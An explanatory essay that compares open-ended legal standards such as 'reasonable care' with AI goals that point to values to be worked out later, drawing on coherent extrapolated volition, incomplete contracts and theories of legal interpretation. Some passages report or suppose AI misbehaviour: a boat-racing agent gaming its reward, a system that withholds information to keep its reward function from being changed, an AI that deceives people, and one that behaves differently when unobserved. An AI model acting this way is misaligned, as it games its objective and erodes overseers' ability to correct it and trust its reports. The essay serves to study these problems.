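# Open-ended legal standards as evidence about goals left to later interpreters

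## What does it mean to set a goal by pointing?

Open-ended legal standards are terms in laws and contracts, such as "reasonable care" and "good faith", that impose a duty and leave a later decision-maker, usually a court, to work out what the duty requires. A worker told to "keep the ladder 1.2 metres from the wall" can check the distance with a tape measure, but a worker told to "take reasonable care" has to judge the ground, the weather and the job. If somebody falls, a court may judge these again months later and reach a different answer.

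Some researchers have proposed giving advanced AI systems goals with the same structure, in which the developers describe where to look for their values and the system works out what those values require. Nobody has yet seen how such a goal works over decades. Lawyers have long experience with open-ended terms, including cases where the meaning of a term changed greatly without any change in its wording. How much we can learn about AI from that experience depends on how similar the two cases are.

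Ladder rules include both exact measurements and open-ended standards. *Ladders*, a construction regulation from the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), requires the foot of a leaning ladder to stand out from the wall by about a quarter of the ladder's working length, or 1.2 metres for a 4.8-metre ladder. For wooden ladders that workers build on site with spliced side rails, the fraction is one-eighth. British guidance in the Ladder Association's *Safe Use of Ladders and Stepladders* (2021) gives nearly the same angle as the quarter-length rule, 75 degrees, with one unit out for every four up. A fraction works better than a fixed distance because a 2.4-metre ladder with its foot 1.2 metres out would lean at only 60 degrees. But no fraction can keep a ladder from slipping on a wet steel deck. For slippery surfaces, OSHA says slip-resistant feet may not substitute for "care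 in placing, lashing, or holding a ladder", and it does not list what that care involves.

### The parts of a pointer

A *pointer* is a goal or duty that refers to something whose content somebody works out later, such as "what good faith requires". A *direct specification* is a goal or duty whose content is written out in advance. The *drafter* is whoever writes the words: a legislature, a contracting party or an AI developer. The *interpreter* is whoever later decides what the words require: a court, an agency or an AI system. Many instructions mix the two approaches. For example, OSHA's ladder rule requires the foot of a leaning ladder to be "approximately" one-quarter of the ladder's working length out from its top support, so an inspector still has to decide how close is close enough.

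On any given facts, what a pointer requires depends on its words, who interprets it and when. Suppose a roofer leans an untied ladder against a gutter and it slips. If the duty is to take "the care usual in the trade" and most roofers leave their ladders untied, the roofer may have met it. If the duty is to take "reasonable care", a court could find the whole trade careless. A panel of roofers and a panel of safety inspectors may also reach different results when applying "reasonable care", even if everyone involved is honest. And if the accident happened thirty years later, when every hardware shop sold a cheap clip that stops ladders slipping, a roofer who went without the clip would look careless to the same panel applying the same words.

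The change of date is the hardest of these to assess. The drafters may have wanted the duty to become stricter as equipment improved, in which case the later result is what they asked for, or they may have had a fixed set of precautions in mind. The words "reasonable care" fit both intentions, so whether the later reading is faithful depends on which one is used as the benchmark.

Linguists use the similar phrase "deferred reference" for something else. A waiter who says "the ham sandwich is at table seven" means the customer who ordered it, an example that Gawron (2018), in *Deferred Reference*, credits to Geoffrey Nunberg. In *Transfers of Meaning*, Nunberg explains related shifts, such as "I am parked out back", by an obvious correspondence between two sets of things, here cars and their owners. Speakers in these cases leave no content to be settled later.

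### The legal background

The U.S. Courts' *Glossary of Legal Terms* defines the words a newcomer needs in plain language. A *statute* is a law passed by a legislature. A *contract* is an agreement that places legally binding obligations on its parties. A *tort* is a civil wrong or breach of duty to another person, and most disputes about reasonable care are tort cases. *Common law* is a system in which judges develop legal principles through successive decisions. It began in England and is now also used in the United States. A legislature can change those principles by statute, but judges then interpret the statute by common-law methods, so the legislature's correction is also subject to interpretation.

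Courts give content to a standard such as reasonable care roughly as follows. An injured person sues, and a judge or jury decides whether the defendant was careful enough. The loser may *appeal*, or ask a higher court to review the decision. The appeal judges explain their ruling in a written opinion. The majority's opinion can become binding *precedent*, which later judges generally follow in cases with similar facts and issues, unless a party can show that the earlier court was wrong or that the new case differs significantly. Once an appeal court has held that leaving a ladder untied on wet steel is careless, that becomes a settled part of what "reasonable care" means, even though the standard's drafter never wrote it.

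Lawyers call a command like "55 miles an hour" a *rule* and one like "drive with reasonable care" a *standard*. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes them by when they get their content. A rule gets its content before people act, while a standard gets much of its content afterwards, when someone applies it to what they did. He keeps this separate from how simple or complicated a law is. OSHA's ladder regulation, for example, is complicated, covering rung spacing, cage dimensions and the drop test for safety devices, but nearly all of it consists of rules. On Kaplow's definition, precedent gradually turns parts of a standard into rules, because once a court has decided a case about an untied ladder, the next roofer can look it up before climbing.

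### Why an AI developer would point

A developer who wanted to do without pointers would have to write out everything the system should care about. Bostrom (2014) points out in *Superintelligence* that no programming language has a built-in term for happiness. A programmer could define it through other human concepts, but each of those would also need a definition, and so on until everything was expressed in mathematical operators and memory addresses. This is less of an obstacle for today's language models, which learn the ordinary use of "happiness" from text. Making the right concept govern what the system does is a further problem.

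One shortcut is to replace the value with something measurable. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) describes a 2002 proposal to program a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) to maximise human happiness. A critic wondered how the program would measure its success. Happy people tend to smile, so it might count smiling faces.

A list of principles fails differently, through what it leaves out. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) imagines human values as a sum of components, U₁(x) + U₂(x) + … + U₂₄₅(x), where x is a state of the world. Ten commandments might roughly capture the first ten. A system that maximised only those ten would give no weight to U₁₁ through U₂₄₅, and might keep people from harm at the cost of their liberty. He grants that human psychology does not really work through utility functions (numerical scores for outcomes). The sum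 only illustrates that a powerful optimiser will trade away whatever has no score.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* calls a mathematically complete utility function impossible to specify, because no physical computer could map and evaluate every possibility. That rules out a table with an entry for each situation, but not a short description, such as a pointer, that settles the entries as they come up. *Superintelligence 14*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book, raises another doubt about the case against listing: the famous failures show only that a few people thinking briefly produced no watertight specification, and nobody knows what a thousand researchers would manage in a decade. The guide also gives the usual reply, that a specification with one small error may be nearly worthless, like a phone number with one wrong digit, but notes that people dispute how far this holds.

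Bostrom calls the alternative *indirect normativity*. In the guide's summary, the developers specify a way to specify what they value, which leaves the hard intellectual work to the AI. The EA Forum's *Indirect normativity* gives a typical form, in which the values are whatever a rational agent would hold under idealised conditions. Developers can give the AI either the goal of carrying out the idealising procedure or the goal of satisfying whatever the procedure would output if somebody ran it. The legal counterparts would be "do what the court orders" and "do what a court would order". Most people who try to take reasonable care follow the second, since they act long before any court hears a case.

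### Coherent extrapolated volition

The best-known proposal of this type is ten years older than Bostrom's book. Yudkowsky introduces it with an example in which Fred wants a diamond that is in box B, but guesses that it is in box A and asks for that box. A helper who knows where the diamond is and gives him box A has done as he asked without helping him. Yudkowsky uses "volition" for what Fred would choose if he knew where the diamond was, as opposed to what he decides now.

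This is an easy case, because the Fred who knows differs from the real one by a single fact. Yudkowsky then makes Fred a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI, and asks what code Fred would want a benevolent AI to run. Fred would need years of education before he could answer, and different courses of education would probably lead him to different code. Yudkowsky calls the procedure that gets from the real Fred to the educated one the "dynamic". He points out that calling a process by that name doesn't guarantee anything about it, since someone could also use the name for a process that replaces Fred with a potted plant and reads his wishes off the leaves.

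*Coherent extrapolated volition* (CEV) applies the idea to humankind. Its target is "our wish if we knew more, thought faster", were more like the people we would like to be, and had grown up further together. The system is to act where these wishes agree. The wishes are to be "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated, interpreted as we wish that interpreted". Yudkowsky explains that the clause on interpretation allows the procedure to rewrite itself or replace itself entirely. CEV is thus a starting procedure for asking what procedure people want, and the answer could be something other than extrapolation.

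A statute with such a clause would let a court revise the rules of interpretation and then hand its jurisdiction to a successor it had designed. The approach appeals to Yudkowsky because the programmers need not get everything right the first time. He also allows that different adequate starting points might lead to different stable end points, or might all converge. If they do not converge, the drafter's first choice of interpreter permanently determines the outcome, and each end point would be acceptable by its own standards.

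Yudkowsky offers three measures, which he calls ad hoc, for judging an extrapolation of what a person would want. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person's present self. At short distance, the person would readily agree after hearing the explanation; at medium distance, the result would seem obvious only after long education and argument; at long distance, the person would find it incomprehensible. *Spread* is unpredictability, as when the best anyone can predict is a 30 per cent chance that Fred will want a banana tomorrow. *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as when Fred would not want the banana if he had it but would complain if he did not. When one human helps another, Yudkowsky would allow only short distances, because people extrapolate badly and like to meddle in other people's lives.

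Distance and spread should weaken a "do this" to the AI much faster than a "don't do that". If spread and muddle grow too large, a young system should leave the matter pending and call a programmer, or shut down, rather than guess. A judge, by contrast, generally has to rule on a dispute however muddled the drafters were. Yudkowsky became unsure of part of this design within the same essay. Rules that tie the system's influence to the degree of agreement might make a poor starting procedure too hard to replace, so he made them optional.

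Critics have doubted that the goal being pointed to exists. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) rejects the idea that humanity has a hidden goal that AI must help discover, and argues that people instead have their own culture's "thick and particularistic morality". *Positive Alignment* (2026) likewise does not assume that human flourishing extrapolates to one coherent end point. *Position* (2026) objects that coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) has no test of correctness except what humanity would want, so a system would deceive people if it concluded that idealised humans endorse some benevolent deception. It proposes minimum standards of accuracy, honesty, competence and lawfulness that extrapolated wishes cannot override. These add fixed constraints to a pointer, though lawfulness is itself a pointer to whatever the law requires.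 Bostrom, in *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification* (2014), counted CEV among the candidates for a first-best solution and thought it might be very difficult to implement.

Disagreement among cultures would leave coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) with little to act on, and Yudkowsky wanted the attempt to fail visibly and safely if that happened. Such disagreement does much less harm to "reasonable care", because only the courts of one legal system have to agree, and only well enough to decide what care is reasonable with a ladder.

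### What a concept picks out

All of this assumes that the system can tell what Fred's words are about. John Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* (2020) challenges that assumption with a simple model of a human as an agent that has a causal model of the world and picks the action with the highest expected utility. Most variables in the agent's causal model are *latent*, meaning that the agent infers them and never observes them directly. For example, people infer trees, cars and other people's happiness from the light that reaches their eyes. Human values are about these latent variables. People want strangers, including those they will never meet, to be happy rather than merely appear happy. The pointers problem is to find which features of the real world, if any, correspond to these variables, and to say what "correspond" means.

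There is a good candidate for what "tree" points to, because trees form a repeating pattern, and even an alien could notice that studying one tree helps to predict the next. "Ghost" probably refers to nothing, so a person who wants the ghosts to be happy has not given the AI a target. In a grimmer example from Wentworth, an AI shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks for a ranking. Some of those worlds include a genocide in an obscure country. The person notices the genocide only when a news picture shows mass graves, and ranks those worlds lower. The AI concludes that people want genocides kept out of the news.

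Asking the person to rank the AI's actions instead does not help much, because the person cannot foresee what the actions will do and may lack the concepts to describe them. An AI that reasons with the person's model of the world will repeat the person's mistakes, but a better model may not contain the things the person cares about. Judges rarely face so severe a problem, because they and the legislators share a language and most of their model of the world.

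Wentworth's AI fails because it has the wrong target. A system can also work out exactly what its developers meant and pursue something else. These failures are independent, and courts are capable of both. One judge may misunderstand what the legislature wanted while another understands it but prefers a different policy, and their rulings may be identical. Clearer drafting can help the judge who misunderstood, but the other judge already understood the original wording. For the same reason, an AI model's correct explanation of what reasonable care requires is evidence that it understands the phrase, but much weaker evidence about what it will do when nobody is asking. Yudkowsky treated choosing a goal and engineering a self-modifying system to keep it as separate problems, and thought that without the engineering the designer's intentions "will be irrelevant to the outcome".

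## Why do drafters leave terms for later courts to fill?

AI developers consider pointers because they do not know how to write out everything they value. Legislators and contracting parties often leave terms open for a more ordinary reason, that writing things out takes time and money. OSHA specified the angle of a ladder in numbers, and with more staff and more years it could presumably have said more about wet steel decks too. Economists have worked out roughly when the extra effort is worthwhile, which explains many open terms but not those that drafters left open because they disagreed. We can learn less about faithfulness from those terms, since a court can hardly be faithful to an aim that the drafters did not have in common.

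### Writing costs and application costs

In Kaplow's model, rules cost more to write than standards but less to apply, because everyone who wants to comply with a standard and every court that hears a dispute has to work out what it requires. He also expects people to follow rules more closely than standards, because they can cheaply find out what a rule requires before they act.

Suppose that a ladder rule costs 100 to write, because an agency has to test ladders and hold hearings, and 1 to apply in each case. A standard of reasonable care costs 5 to write and 4 to apply. After n cases, the rule has cost 100 + n and the standard 5 + 4n, so the standard is cheaper through the 31st case and the rule is cheaper from the 32nd on.

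| Number of cases | Total cost of the rule | Total cost of the standard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | 9 |
| 10 | 110 | 45 |
| 31 | 131 | 129 |
| 32 | 132 | 133 |
| 1,000 | 1,100 | 4,005 |

The figures are invented, but they show why frequency matters so much. Roofers lean ladders against gutters every day, so a rule about the angle soon justifies the hearings. A rule for an unusual combination of ladder, surface and weather may never do so, and a drafter who faces many such combinations will usually do better with a standard.

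Precedent can make a standard cheaper to apply. If the tenth case goes to appeal, and the opinion is clear enough that every later application costs 1 instead of 4, the standard costs 35 + n in total and the rule never becomes cheaper. With these numbers, the same is true whenever the courts settle the question within 31 cases. A legislature that trusts its courts to publish clear opinions therefore has a reason to specify less in the statute.

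The choice also depends on whose costs the drafter counts. A legislature pays for the writing, while litigants, courts and careful roofers pay for most of the applying. A legislature that looked only at its own budget would compare 100 with 5 and choose the standard, however many cases it expected. *Anticipating Litigation in Contract Design* (Scott and Triantis, 2006) gives a related reason to expect better choices from the parties to a commercial contract. Legislators decide collectively and on other people's behalf, whereas each side in a deal has its own lawyer.

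### Incomplete contracts

Economists call a contract *complete* if it states what each side must do in every situation that could arise. Real contracts are incomplete, including some that look finished. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, give the example of a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. The parties probably do not mean to require delivery if a hurricane wipes out the crop, or payment if the peas are rotten, but they have not said so.

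Some gaps exist because the parties didn't foresee an event, such as a hurricane, and others because planning for every possible disaster would cost more than the goods are worth. Some facts also matter to the parties but are hard to prove to a court, such as how hard somebody worked. Promises of "best efforts" are common in commercial contracts, although many contract theorists concluded that parties would avoid them because no judge could tell whether anyone had kept such a promise.

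Scott and Triantis explain that drafters use vague terms to trade one cost for another. A precise term costs the parties money at the "front end," before they sign. A vague term moves the cost to the "back end," where a court has to decide what the term required. The parties pay the back-end cost only for the situation that arises, and they may avoid it by settling. With a vague term, they delegate to the court the choice of *proxies*, the facts that will count as evidence of performance. A contract for a ten-pound widget makes weight the proxy, but under a contract for a "merchantable" widget, the court must decide whether weight matters.

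Courts do not have to be very accurate for this to work. In one of Scott and Triantis's examples, a seller can save $200 by putting a cheap veneer on a widget when the contract calls for a premium one. The damages are $400, and a court would award them against a cheating seller 75 per cent of the time and against an honest seller less than 25 per cent of the time. Cheating therefore raises the seller's expected damages from under $100 to $300, an increase of more than the $200 saved.

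Drafters delegate mainly because the court will know facts that the parties could not. For example, Eastern Air Lines signed a long-term contract to buy jet fuel from Gulf Oil at a price tied to a published index for crude oil. After the oil crisis of the 1970s, government regulation stopped the index from following the market, and the court refused to choose a replacement. Scott and Triantis suggest that the companies could have named the index and added "any other appropriate index", which would have invited the court to choose one that still followed the market.

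Hindsight has limits, though. The parties know things about their own businesses that they could never prove in court, and where this private knowledge matters most, they do better to set the proxy when they sign. A standard whose content depends on later events also cannot guide someone who must invest before the uncertainty is resolved.

Vague terms are also harder to game. Baseball clubs could easily pay players by the home run, but they seldom do, because a player might then swing for home runs when the team needed something else. They more often tie bonuses to honours such as Most Valuable Player, for which other people judge the whole season. Scott and Triantis argue that a vague contract term has a similar effect. A person who cannot predict which proxy for performance a court will pick may do best by doing the job well, and has less reason to doctor the evidence on any one proxy.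 This depends on the court, rather than the person doing the job, choosing the proxy. But an AI system told to do "what good faith requires" would, at least at first, choose the proxy for its own work.

Drafters may not reason this way much in practice. According to Thomas (2023), in *Rational Contract Design*, the cost-balancing account is the traditional one among contract theorists. But practising lawyers have barely heard of it, Thomas reports, and it ignores how negotiations typically go. The account may be better at explaining when open terms are useful than what a drafter was thinking.

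AEI's *Will AI Agents Make the Perfect Contract*, a think-tank commentary, describes a recent model by Corrao, Flynn and Sastry in which even billion-dollar contracts stay vague because the parties balance the same two costs. AI could shift that balance. Hoffman, in *The Decline (and Fall) of Contracts' Empire?*, describes a New York tenant who used ChatGPT to write a legalistic letter to her landlord and got the building's broken laundry machines fixed. He asks whether such help will make contracts more or less complete. Scott and Triantis's reasoning implies that drafters will use more vague terms if arguing about contracts becomes cheap, but AI also makes precise terms cheaper to draft.

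### Terms left open because the drafters disagreed

In 1990 the US Congress passed a civil rights bill that expressly covered many lawsuits already under way. President George H. W. Bush vetoed it, citing its retroactivity rules among his reasons. The version that became law in 1991 said little more than that it took effect on enactment, and members of Congress gave conflicting accounts on the record of what this meant. In *Landgraf v. USI Film Products* (1994), the Supreme Court majority thought it likely that leaving out the express language was part of the compromise that got the law passed. It decided the case by applying the default presumption against retroactive laws.

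Congress left this gap because its members could not have agreed on what the missing language should say. The effort of drafting had little to do with it, since Congress had already drafted that language once.

Contracting parties hide disagreements too. Two companies may notice that they understand "prompt delivery" differently and keep quiet, because raising the point could prevent a deal and each expects to win the argument later. A party can also stay silent to protect a secret. A roofer who asks for a clause about what happens if he falls ill reveals something about his health to the client. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield list this kind of concealment among the strategic reasons for incomplete contracts.

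Another motive is to avoid blame. A legislator who votes for "reasonable" safety measures can tell workers that the law protects them and employers that it requires nothing excessive. Years later a court has to disappoint one of the two groups, and the legislator can join that group in criticizing the court.

Motives like these are hard to document because the people who have them seldom write them down. Gluck and Bressman (2013) surveyed 137 congressional staff members who work on drafting. According to Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, 99 per cent said Congress means government agencies to fill gaps about implementation details, 93 per cent said the same of matters within an agency's expertise, and less than 40 per cent said so of major policy questions. Staff may prefer to give respectable answers, and the question was about agencies, not courts. Still, if most drafters do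 not mean to hand over major questions, a major question left in a vague phrase is more likely to be there through compromise or oversight. Oversight may be common, as Bressman reports in *Reclaiming the Legal Fiction of Congressional Delegation* that some critics think Congress is unlikely to consider who should interpret its words at all.

What a court can be faithful to depends partly on why the drafters left a gap. If legislators wrote "reasonable care" to save drafting time, they had an aim, such as fewer falls at a bearable cost, and a later court can ask what serves it. If they merely overlooked a question, the rest of the statute may still show what they were trying to do. In *Landgraf*, the two sides in Congress shared an aim for future lawsuits but not for pending ones, so a court that announced what Congress had wanted for pending lawsuits would have been inventing it. At most,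 the legislators had agreed to let the courts decide by their usual methods.

Some lawyers doubt that a legislature ever has a shared aim. Gluck and Bressman discuss the argument that no document can reflect the intent of 535 members of Congress, but their findings complicate the matter. Nonpartisan professional drafters write much of the statutory text, and on some committees, including the Senate Finance Committee, members never vote on that text, only on a description in layman's terms of what the bill is meant to do. Manning (2015) concludes that the survey leaves the basic scepticism about legislative intent unchanged. Even so, committee members who approve such a description have agreed on something, though perhaps not on the word later disputed in court.

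An AI developer's list of principles could contain the same sort of compromise. If half the staff take "fair" to mean equal treatment and the other half equal outcomes, they may all be willing to sign a document that says "fair". No later system, however capable, could recover an agreed meaning, because the staff never settled on one.

### Reward functions as incomplete contracts

The comparison between contracts and AI goals goes back to Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield. They write about the *reward function*, which scores a system's actions during training and so sets its goal. OpenAI once rewarded a system for the points it earned in a boat-racing video game. The system learned to score highly by circling around the targets without finishing the race. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield see such a reward function as a contract with a gap. They call these errors "routine, predictable, and largely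 unavoidable", and want designers to plan for incompleteness, as economists do with contracts.

Most of the reasons contracts are incomplete also apply to reward functions. Designers cannot foresee everything, careful engineering is expensive, and no known technique can teach some goals. The strategic reasons apply less well, since engineers do not bargain with a machine over its reward. But a system that expected its designers to rewrite its reward function might withhold information from them to keep the one it had.

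Their central example is a robot that learns to carry boxes across an empty room. After training, somebody puts a vase in its path. The robot knocks the vase over because its reward function covers only boxes and nothing outside the function fills the gap. A human worker whose contract also mentions only boxes will walk around the vase. Her contract contains *implied terms*, unwritten obligations that law and custom supply. If she breaks the vase, she may have to pay for it, lose her job or her reputation, or feel ashamed. She and her employer also know they can expect a neutral process to fill the gap in the contract if they disagree about the vase.

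Adding a penalty for broken vases would help little, because the boxes might contain medical equipment that injured people urgently need, or the vase might be sacred to those same people. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think that writing a community's norms into a machine is as hopeless as writing a complete contract. They want machines that can predict which actions a community would judge wrongful and count that judgment against those actions. They offer this as a conjecture and do not build such a machine.

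Stanczak, Meade and colleagues (2025) extend the comparison to language models in *Societal Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment*, which Hadfield co-wrote. They point out that an instruction to avoid "harmful bias" is incomplete because what counts as harmful or as bias depends on the context. They look to social norms, economics and contract law for ways to fill such gaps, but they deliberately leave out technical details and describe the implications for language models as underexplored. Other researchers have worked since 2022 on using law more broadly to guide AI. Language models, unlike the robot, can usually produce the answer that a worker should walk around the vase.

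Getting a system to give that knowledge weight is harder. Two papers from 2026 start from much the same mechanism and take opposite views of it. *Alignment as Institutional Design* proposes leaving an agent's preferences alone and changing the consequences of its actions, just as property rights make theft a worse option than trade. *Rewarded for Not Getting Caught* treats this as the weakness of training by reward, which can teach a norm only as a penalty for breaking it and cannot remove the forbidden act from the agent's options. The worker's shame does not depend on anyone seeing her break the vase. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield hoped to give machines something similar, a penalty that applies whenever the community *would* condemn an act. But a trainer who works only through rewards can penalize a broken vase only when somebody notices it.

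## When is a later reading faithful to the drafters?

Suppose a statute requires "reasonable care," and a court blames a roofer for not using a ladder clip invented long after the statute was passed. Whether the court is being faithful to the legislature depends on what its reading of "reasonable care" is supposed to match. Lawyers have at least four answers, and people who argue over whether a court has been faithful are often relying on different ones.

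### Four benchmarks

The narrowest benchmark is the drafters' *expected applications*, the results they thought their words would produce in particular cases. If the legislators expected courts to excuse anyone who set a ladder at the proper angle, the ruling against the roofer departs from that expectation. They had no expectations about the clip itself, because nobody sold one then.

A court can instead match the drafters' *purpose*, what they wanted the words to achieve, such as fewer falls at a bearable cost. A cheap clip serves that purpose, so the ruling is faithful by this measure. The purpose need not be one that any legislator had in mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Interpretation* credits the seminal account to Henry Hart and Albert Sacks, who told interpreters to assume that a legislature consists of "reasonable persons pursuing reasonable purposes reasonably".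 Interpreters who do this must decide what is reasonable, so they read some of their own views into the purpose.

"Reasonable" also names a value, and a court can ask what that value, as best understood, requires. Suppose the legislators thought that protecting a hired labourer deserved less effort than protecting a householder. A court faithful to their actual purpose might have to respect that opinion, but a court asking what care really is reasonable would treat it as the legislators' mistake about their own standard.

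Finally, a court can use the *method of interpretation* that the drafters took for granted. Legislators who vote for "reasonable care" know roughly how judges will apply it. Judges will hear evidence, consult precedents and ask what a careful person would have done. A ruling reached this way is faithful even if the legislators would have disliked it.

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz thought that the intention behind legislation is largely an intention to make law and to have the text mean what lawyers will take it to mean under the conventions of their legal culture. A member who votes for a bill without reading it, and without any view about the cases it will govern, still has this intention. Hundreds of legislators can share it, which answers the usual doubt about whether a legislature can intend anything. But a judge learns very little from it except to follow the conventions.

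Those conventions can lead a court to depart from the words of a text. Law & Liberty's *The Challenge of Naming the Modern Originalist Movement* gives the example of the absurdity rule, which applied when the US Constitution was written. Under that rule, judges would not follow a provision's ordinary meaning if it was absurd. A modern court that keeps to the founders' method may therefore have to depart from what their text meant.

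Expected applications are often the easiest of the four to discover, but they are hard to defend as binding. Solum (2023), in *Original Expected Applications Redux*, gives several reasons. Drafters can be wrong about the consequences of their own words. The states ratified the text of the Constitution, not anyone's predictions about it. People also predicted different things, or nothing, and there is no agreed way to combine their predictions. Solum still counts expected applications as strong evidence of what the words meant, but he objects when judges use them as a shortcut, for instance by reasoning that the death penalty must be constitutional because nobody in 1791 expected the Constitution to abolish it. Jack Balkin similarly argued in *Abortion and Original Meaning* (2006) that judges owe fidelity to the original meaning and its underlying principles but not to the original expected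 application.

### Concepts and conceptions

Ronald Dworkin, an American legal philosopher, made the best-known case for reading open terms by the value they name. Many lawyers assumed that a phrase such as "due process of law" covered only the abuses that its framers had in mind or would have recognised. In The New York Review of Books in 1972, Dworkin compared the framers to a father who tells his children not to treat other people unfairly. The father could give examples, but he would not accept that he had meant only those. He expects his children to apply the instruction to situations he has never thought about. If one of them convinces him that something he considered fair was unfair, he will admit it and say that his instruction had covered it all along.

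Dworkin called this the difference between a *concept* and a *conception*. People share the concept of unfairness if they agree on many standard cases and use these to test the doubtful ones. A conception is one person's theory of what makes the standard cases unfair, and rival conceptions lead to different answers in doubtful cases. The father appealed to the concept. He would have given his children a conception if he had listed his wishes about controversial examples or told them to settle hard cases by Jeremy Bentham's utilitarian ethics. The children are not free to do as they like, because some conceptions are better than others and they may choose a bad one.

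On this view, the constitutional ban on "cruel and unusual punishments" is complete as written. If the framers had added a list of punishments, they would have changed the instruction without making the appeal to cruelty more precise.

Solum (2015), in *The Fixation Thesis*, answers Dworkin by extending another of Dworkin's examples. Ben tells his estate agent, Alice, to get the highest price she can for his house but to do nothing unfair. Alice thinks bluffing is unfair, and Ben does not. Dworkin thought she might well conclude that Ben had ruled out bluffing. Solum continues the conversation. Ben explains that fair negotiation, as he understands it, requires honesty about the facts but lets negotiators hide their intentions. Alice replies that her conception of fairness is the best one, so he has told her not to bluff. Solum argues that she has then stopped trying to understand Ben and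 is substituting her own instructions for his. Ben works out that bluffing is allowed from a general theory of fairness, not from a list of expected applications.

Dworkin said that framers who wanted to lay down a conception would have used the language people normally use to do so. Solum thinks people seldom use such language. In ordinary speech, he says, they use "fair" and "right" to express their own judgments, and they specify whose theory they mean only in philosophical discussion. Both men argue from how people generally talk, but Solum says only historical evidence about a particular provision can settle what its drafters meant.

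Whether a later reading is faithful depends largely on how far the drafter trusts the interpreter. The father in Dworkin's example thinks his children might teach him something, and he will be there to hear their arguments. The constitution-makers in Solum's example have won a rare majority for their view and want to protect it from future judges, whom politicians will select. Solum writes that, given the choice, "they will choose their own conception every time". This is too strong, because legislators who cannot agree on a conception may leave the matter to the courts, as Congress did over pending lawsuits in 1991. But he is right that drafters cannot guarantee the use of the best conception by ordering it, because a judge will apply whichever conception the judge believes is best.

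An AI developer who writes "be fair" has to decide whether the instruction refers to the concept of fairness or to the developer's own conception of it. Caputo's *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) treats AI models as closely analogous to judges, because both apply language to situations that its drafters did not describe. One reason to appeal to the concept is that the developer's conception may be bad. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* gives the example of Ancient Greeks who tell a superintelligence to promote the virtues they admire, including a glorious death in battle. Coherent extrapolated volition was meant to avoid this sort of mistake. A developer who shares Solum's distrust of interpreters has a reason to write down a conception instead and accept its faults.

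### Fixed meaning and open texture

Solum is an *originalist*, a constitutional theorist who wants courts to follow the Constitution's original meaning. He divides originalism into two claims. The *fixation thesis* is that the meaning of each provision became fixed when people framed and ratified it. The *constraint principle* is that judges and officials ought to keep to that meaning. He supports the fixation thesis with ordinary examples, such as a thirteenth-century letter, whose reader needs to know what its words meant then. Similarly, the Constitution promises the states protection against "domestic violence", which in the eighteenth century meant roughly violence within a state, such as an uprising. People now use the phrase for violence within a family, but that has not changed what the clause communicated.

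Law can still move away from a fixed meaning. Solum discusses a thought experiment by Mark Stein in which courts apply the clause to insurrections, then to gang warfare, then to street crime and finally to assaults on spouses, and the Supreme Court upholds each step. Solum accepts that this could happen. The fixation thesis would still be true, because the law would have changed while the content of the text stayed the same. Any objection would have to rest on the constraint principle, which is a claim about what judges ought to do and needs its own defence.

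Solum acknowledges that the fixation thesis does not refute Dworkin either. If the framers used "cruel" for the general concept, that concept is what became fixed, and each later court has to work out what is cruel. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a theory that lets courts forbid punishments because they are in fact cruel can satisfy the originalists' own definition of originalism, yet both sides normally call it non-originalist.

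Other scholars doubt that every provision had a single original meaning. *The Chimerical Concept of Original Public Meaning* accepts that *two* in "two Senators" means two, but argues that where the founding generation disagreed about a provision, history contains no single detailed meaning for judges to recover. *The "Fixation Thesis" and Other Falsehoods* (2020) takes its epigraph from the philosopher Hans-Georg Gadamer, who held that law becomes concrete only when it is applied.

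The English legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart explained why even agreed wording leaves some cases unsettled. He said that general language has an *open texture*: it works smoothly in most ordinary cases but proves indeterminate at some point. In his example, a rule that bans vehicles from a park plainly covers cars, but it may not be clear whether it covers a child's electric toy car. In a passage that Caputo quotes, Hart named two handicaps of anyone who legislates for the future, "relative ignorance of fact" and "relative indeterminacy of aim". The drafters did not foresee the toy car, so they never decided how much quiet to give up for a child's pleasure. A court that rules on the toy car has to strike that balance itself. Its ruling may be sensible or silly, but it cannot be unfaithful to the drafters' aim on this point, because they had none.

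Dworkin's father, by contrast, thinks that his instruction already applied to the case he had not foreseen and that his children can apply it wrongly. This disagreement matters for pointers because a more capable interpreter may be better at finding an answer that already exists. If Hart is right about a case, though, the drafters never made a decision for such an interpreter to find.

### Can later interpreters correct the drafters?

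An argument in the philosophy of language, which Hilary Putnam and Saul Kripke developed for words such as "water" and "gold", offers Dworkin some support. Speakers use "water" for whatever is the same kind of stuff as the stuff in rivers and rain, though they may not know what makes it that kind. Chemists later found that this stuff is H₂O, so "water" already referred to H₂O in 1700, when nobody had heard of it. Someone in 1700 who called another clear liquid "water" was mistaken, even if all the neighbours agreed, and a chemist who later corrects the mistake does not change the word's meaning.

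The US Constitution uses a word of this type when it forbids the states to make anything except gold and silver coin legal tender. Solum imagines framers who mistake a form of pyrite, or fool's gold, for gold because the two look and behave exactly alike. Coins made of this pyrite would still not qualify, because "gold" refers to the element with 79 protons in its nucleus. A later court that rejected the coins would be following what the framers wrote, even though they expected the clause to allow such coins.

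Michael Moore and David Brink carried the argument into law more generally. In one of Moore's examples, a statute allows surgeons to take organs from the dead, and doctors at the time identify death by a stopped heart. Doctors later learn to revive some people whose hearts have stopped. Those people were not dead, and a court can say so without any change to the statute. Moore and Brink thought moral words could work similarly. Moore proposed that many legal and moral terms refer to *functional kinds*, whose members share a function the way samples of gold share an atomic structure. If "cruel" refers to a real property of punishments, drafters can be wrong about which punishments are cruel, just as they can be wrong about which metals are gold.

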